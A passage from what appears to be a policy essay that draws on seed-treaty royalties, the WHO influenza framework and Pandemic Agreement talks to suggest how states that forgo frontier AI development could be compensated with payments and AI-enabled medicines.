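The first royalty came in 2018. Wageningen University & Research's *First Royalty payment to the Treaty's Benefit-sharing Fund* (2018) reports that Nunhems Netherlands, a vegetable seed company, paid $119,083. This was 0.77 per cent of the seed sales of ten varieties it had developed with material from Dutch and German gene banks, so those sales came to about $15.5 million. Nunhems had signed its contract for the Dutch material eight years earlier. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the royalty would have been worth about $60,000 in 2004, when the treaty took effect.

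Part of such a delay comes from how long plants take to grow. A wild or traditional variety may resist a disease but have small, bitter fruit. To get rid of the unwanted traits, breeders cross it with a commercial variety, select the offspring that carry the resistance, and cross those with the commercial variety again, often for five or more generations. Each generation has to grow to maturity. Breeders then test the best plants in different places over several seasons, and many countries run their own tests, often for two seasons, before a company may sell the seed. Money can speed up selection by paying for greenhouses and genetic tests, but field trials still take whole seasons, much as drug trials need time to follow patients.

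The contract's wording also kept payments low. Many companies protect new varieties with plant breeders' rights, which generally leave competitors free to breed from them, so these companies can sell a successful variety and owe the fund nothing. A benefit-sharing agreement for medicines would have the same weakness if the supplier could avoid its duty by choosing a different kind of patent or licence.

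Voluntary contributions from governments such as Norway, Italy and Spain filled the gap, and the fund began making grants in 2009, nine years before the first royalty. Norway pledged a yearly sum equal to 0.1 per cent of the value of seed sold in the country, so its payments did not depend on anyone breeding a new variety. By 2018 governments and other donors had given about $20 million, well over a hundred times the first royalty. Farmers in poorer countries therefore received early support, but it came from taxpayers rather than the companies that used the seeds, and most donors were free to stop giving.

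#### The subscription proposal

Negotiators have tried to get companies to pay sooner through subscriptions. Under the proposal Seed World described in 2018, a subscriber would pay a yearly fee for a fixed number of years, based on 70 per cent of its worldwide sales of all crops under the treaty. The fee would not depend on how much material the company took or whether it sold anything bred from it. At an illustrative rate of 0.1 per cent, a company with $1 billion in these sales would pay $700,000 a year from the first year, almost six times the 2018 royalty.

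The International Seed Federation, an industry group, opposed making subscriptions the only option, arguing that they would not suit every user. The objection has some force, because a company that wanted one sample would owe a fee on all its sales of covered crops, including products developed without material from the pool.

Governments met in Lima in November 2025 to settle the reforms but failed to agree after 12 years of negotiations (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *11th Session of the ITPGRFA Governing Body*, 2025). Timing was part of the dispute. Down To Earth's *The Lima standoff and the rise of "biodiversity cartels"*, an opinion piece that sides with developing countries, says the draft would have widened access immediately but put off setting payment rates until 2027. *Seed Treaty* (Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel, 2025), an account for Third World Network, reports that developing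 countries from Latin America, Africa, the Near East and Asia rejected a last-minute compromise from the Swiss chair.

Changes to the treaty need consensus, so their opposition blocked the reform. Down To Earth's *Access and Benefit Sharing talks in Lima end* reports a postponement of at least two years. Companies could therefore still use the pool under the old terms in late 2026. A frontier state that asked others to stop first and negotiate the size of the benefits later would probably meet similar resistance.

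### The influenza framework

Indonesia objected to a similar arrangement for viruses. For decades, countries had sent influenza samples to a WHO-coordinated network of laboratories, which used them to track the disease and help manufacturers prepare vaccines. Late in 2006, during an outbreak of H5N1 bird flu, Indonesia stopped sending samples. Fidler explains that an Australian company had reportedly developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and that the WHO had acknowledged patent applications on modified samples, filed without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia expected that it would not be able to afford the vaccines its samples had made possible.

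In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to provide $18 million to help Indonesia and five other countries build vaccine factories and a stockpile, but Indonesia still withheld its viruses. In May the WHO's member states passed a resolution that called for timely sharing of viruses and fair sharing of benefits, and Indonesia resumed some sharing in September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*.

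Fidler doubts that Indonesia was right to treat the virus as a national resource under the Convention on Biological Diversity, because the convention aims to conserve species and everyone wanted to eradicate H5N1. But he considers Indonesia's basic legal position plausible, because no treaty in force in 2006 required it to share samples. Indonesia's refusal also threatened vaccine research everywhere, so other governments had a strong reason to negotiate.

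In 2011 they adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, which combines money now with vaccines later.

#### Yearly payments

Vaccine, drug and test manufacturers that use the WHO's laboratory network pay a yearly cash contribution (WHO, *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework*, 2025). Companies have paid more than $350 million so far (Rawlings, Kim and Huvos, *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response*, 2026), an average of about $23 million a year over 15 years. The WHO has spent the money on preparedness in 86 countries.

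Some of that spending should also shorten the wait for the vaccines. It helped 16 countries bring their medicines regulators up to a level that the WHO considers stable and well functioning. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 47 of the 48 countries that had received help with regulation approved at least one vaccine. Eight of these had received no vaccine in the 2009 influenza pandemic, but licensed a COVID-19 vaccine within 15 days of its WHO emergency listing. Rawlings and colleagues work for the WHO and give no comparison with countries that had no help, so it is unclear how much the payments contributed. Still, a restraining state could also use interim payments to train regulators, who would later register a promised drug faster.

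#### Vaccines for a later pandemic

Manufacturers that receive samples of potentially pandemic viruses also sign supply contracts. The WHO's model contract, *SMTA 2*, requires makers of vaccines and antivirals to choose at least two commitments from a list. One is to donate at least 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine to the WHO as they produce it. Another, as *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* notes, is to reserve at least 10 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices.

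By July 2026 the WHO had 17 contracts with manufacturers that expect to make 87 per cent of the world's pandemic influenza vaccine. The manufacturers have promised about 11 per cent of global output, or at most 940 million doses in the first year of production. If each person needed two doses, that would protect 470 million people, roughly one in 17 worldwide. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* also lists up to 5 million courses of antivirals and 250,000 diagnostic kits.

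The contracts specify a percentage, so the WHO's share would grow if factories produced more. Since the doses are due as the factories make them, poorer countries would not have to wait until richer customers had received their orders. This could prevent a repeat of the unequal access to COVID-19 vaccines. Rawlings and colleagues report that high-income countries vaccinated 70 per cent of their people within 12 months, by which time low-income countries had vaccinated only 4 per cent. A benefit-sharing agreement could similarly reserve, from the first batch, a percentage of each new medicine's output for restraining states.

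The vaccine promise is untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009. The contracts bind the companies, but not the governments of the countries where the factories are. Rawlings and colleagues warn that the doses remain subject to national export rules, and several governments restricted exports of COVID-19 vaccines. An agreement on AI-enabled medicines would therefore need to bind the frontier state, as well as its companies, not to block exports.

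The contracts could also become outdated while everyone waits. According to WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts*, the WHO and the manufacturers review them at least every four years and renegotiate if circumstances have changed. In the tuberculosis example, a similar review in 2031, limited to practical matters, could check that the company behind the new drug still exists and still has a plan to supply the restraining state.

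### The Pandemic Agreement's annex

The influenza framework doesn't cover other diseases, so it gave nobody a claim to COVID-19 vaccines. In May 2025 the WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement meant to close that gap. Article 12 creates a system for sharing pathogens, their genetic sequences and the benefits that come from them. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to provide the WHO with 20 per cent of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests as they made it, donating at least half of that share.

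The member states left the details to an annex, which they have not finished. No country can sign or ratify the Agreement until they do, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). On 13 November 2026, after their ninth round of talks, negotiators reported significant progress (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). They plan three more rounds from January to March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target, two years after the Agreement's adoption. Countries would still have to ratify it after that.

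The benefits to be shared in the years between pandemics remain largely undecided. Geng and Yu (2026), in *Navigating the policy landscape*, list monetary contributions and access to medical products among the benefits that Article 12 promises. Yearly payments like those for influenza would therefore fit the Agreement and could start long before the next pandemic. But negotiators have not published an agreed sum or a final list of who would pay. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that negotiators have also discussed whether to leave influenza viruses out of the new system.

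#### Contracts before access

The main dispute is whether companies must commit themselves before they use the material. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that when talks resumed in September 2026, nearly every regional bloc that spoke brought up contracts. Developing countries want these to be binding. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to be able to download genetic sequences anonymously. The WHO would then struggle to show who had used a sequence and owed something in return.

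The African Group has proposed that states or regional centres keep control of samples and data. According to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*, a manufacturer would sign an access agreement with the country or regional centre and a benefit-sharing agreement with the WHO before receiving any samples or data. Companies would therefore make their promises when they most need the material.

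*WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), a briefing from Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for access to medicines, argues that control over samples gives countries less power than they think, because a company may be able to get the same pathogen elsewhere. Brazil's experience with Zika supports this argument. In 2016 Brazil's laws on genetic resources held up access to samples and data, but the virus then spread to Puerto Rico, where US government scientists could easily collect it. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* notes that negotiating with Brazil was then no longer necessary.

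Love proposes enforcing benefit sharing when companies seek permission to sell their products, since governments have more reliable power over sales. Regulators would not have to prove which sample or sequence a company had used.

### Early and late money

| Agreement | Wait for the main benefit | Received early | Received late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merck and INBio, 1991 | Perhaps 20 years | About $1 million in two years, then three renewals | No known royalties |
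| Plant Treaty, in force 2004 | 14 years to the first royalty | Voluntary contributions, mostly from governments | $119,083 in 2018 |
| Influenza framework, 2011 | Until the next influenza pandemic | More than $350 million in 15 years | Up to 940 million doses promised, none due yet |
| Pandemic Agreement, adopted 2025 | Not yet in force | Undecided | Target of 20 per cent of output in a pandemic |

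Merck and the influenza manufacturers paid whether or not research had produced anything new, while royalties, which depended on a successful product, brought in very little. This is a further reason not to tie interim payments to discoveries. The influenza companies may also have found it easier to pay because many of them already sold seasonal vaccines or other products. Frontier AI developers with paying customers are in a similar position, whereas a biotech company with one drug in trials may have no income to share.

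A duty to pay seems to matter as well. The Cali Fund, launched in 2025 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, collects voluntary contributions from companies that profit from genetic data. Its founders expected about $1 billion a year. By 10 November 2026 it had received $10,588 from five small companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). The fund is young and countries have yet to settle its rules, but a state that gives up frontier AI would be unwise to rely on AI companies' goodwill. Governments voluntarily gave far more to the Plant Treaty's fund, but its income still depended on their budgets.

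### What each side can take back

A country that has sent a virus sample abroad can't take it back. Laboratories may have grown it and shared its genetic sequence with researchers around the world. Indonesia had bargaining power only because influenza viruses keep changing, so vaccine makers needed the samples it hadn't yet sent. A country whose seeds are already in several foreign gene banks has much less to withhold.

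A state that has held back its AI programme can't recover those years either, but it can restart the programme. Its restraint also has no substitute, unlike a sample of Zika, because a frontier state worried about one rival's programme gains little if another country promises to abstain. A capable rival therefore has more bargaining power than most providers of seeds or viruses.

The threat to restart is credible only while restarting is worth more than it costs. Suppose a restarted programme would be worth 1 unit a year for ten years, or 7.7 units at a discount rate of 5 per cent, and rebuilding costs 1 unit for every year the programme has been closed. The state would gain by restarting after seven years but lose after eight. If it had stopped in 2027, its threat would not be credible by 2035, two years before the first approval of the tuberculosis drug.

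Love's approach could give the state a threat that lasts longer. The state could allow companies from the frontier state to sell AI services in its market only while they supplied the promised medicines on time. That threat could be just as strong in 2041, or stronger if the market had grown. A small country's market might not matter enough to the companies, so several restraining states would need to act together.
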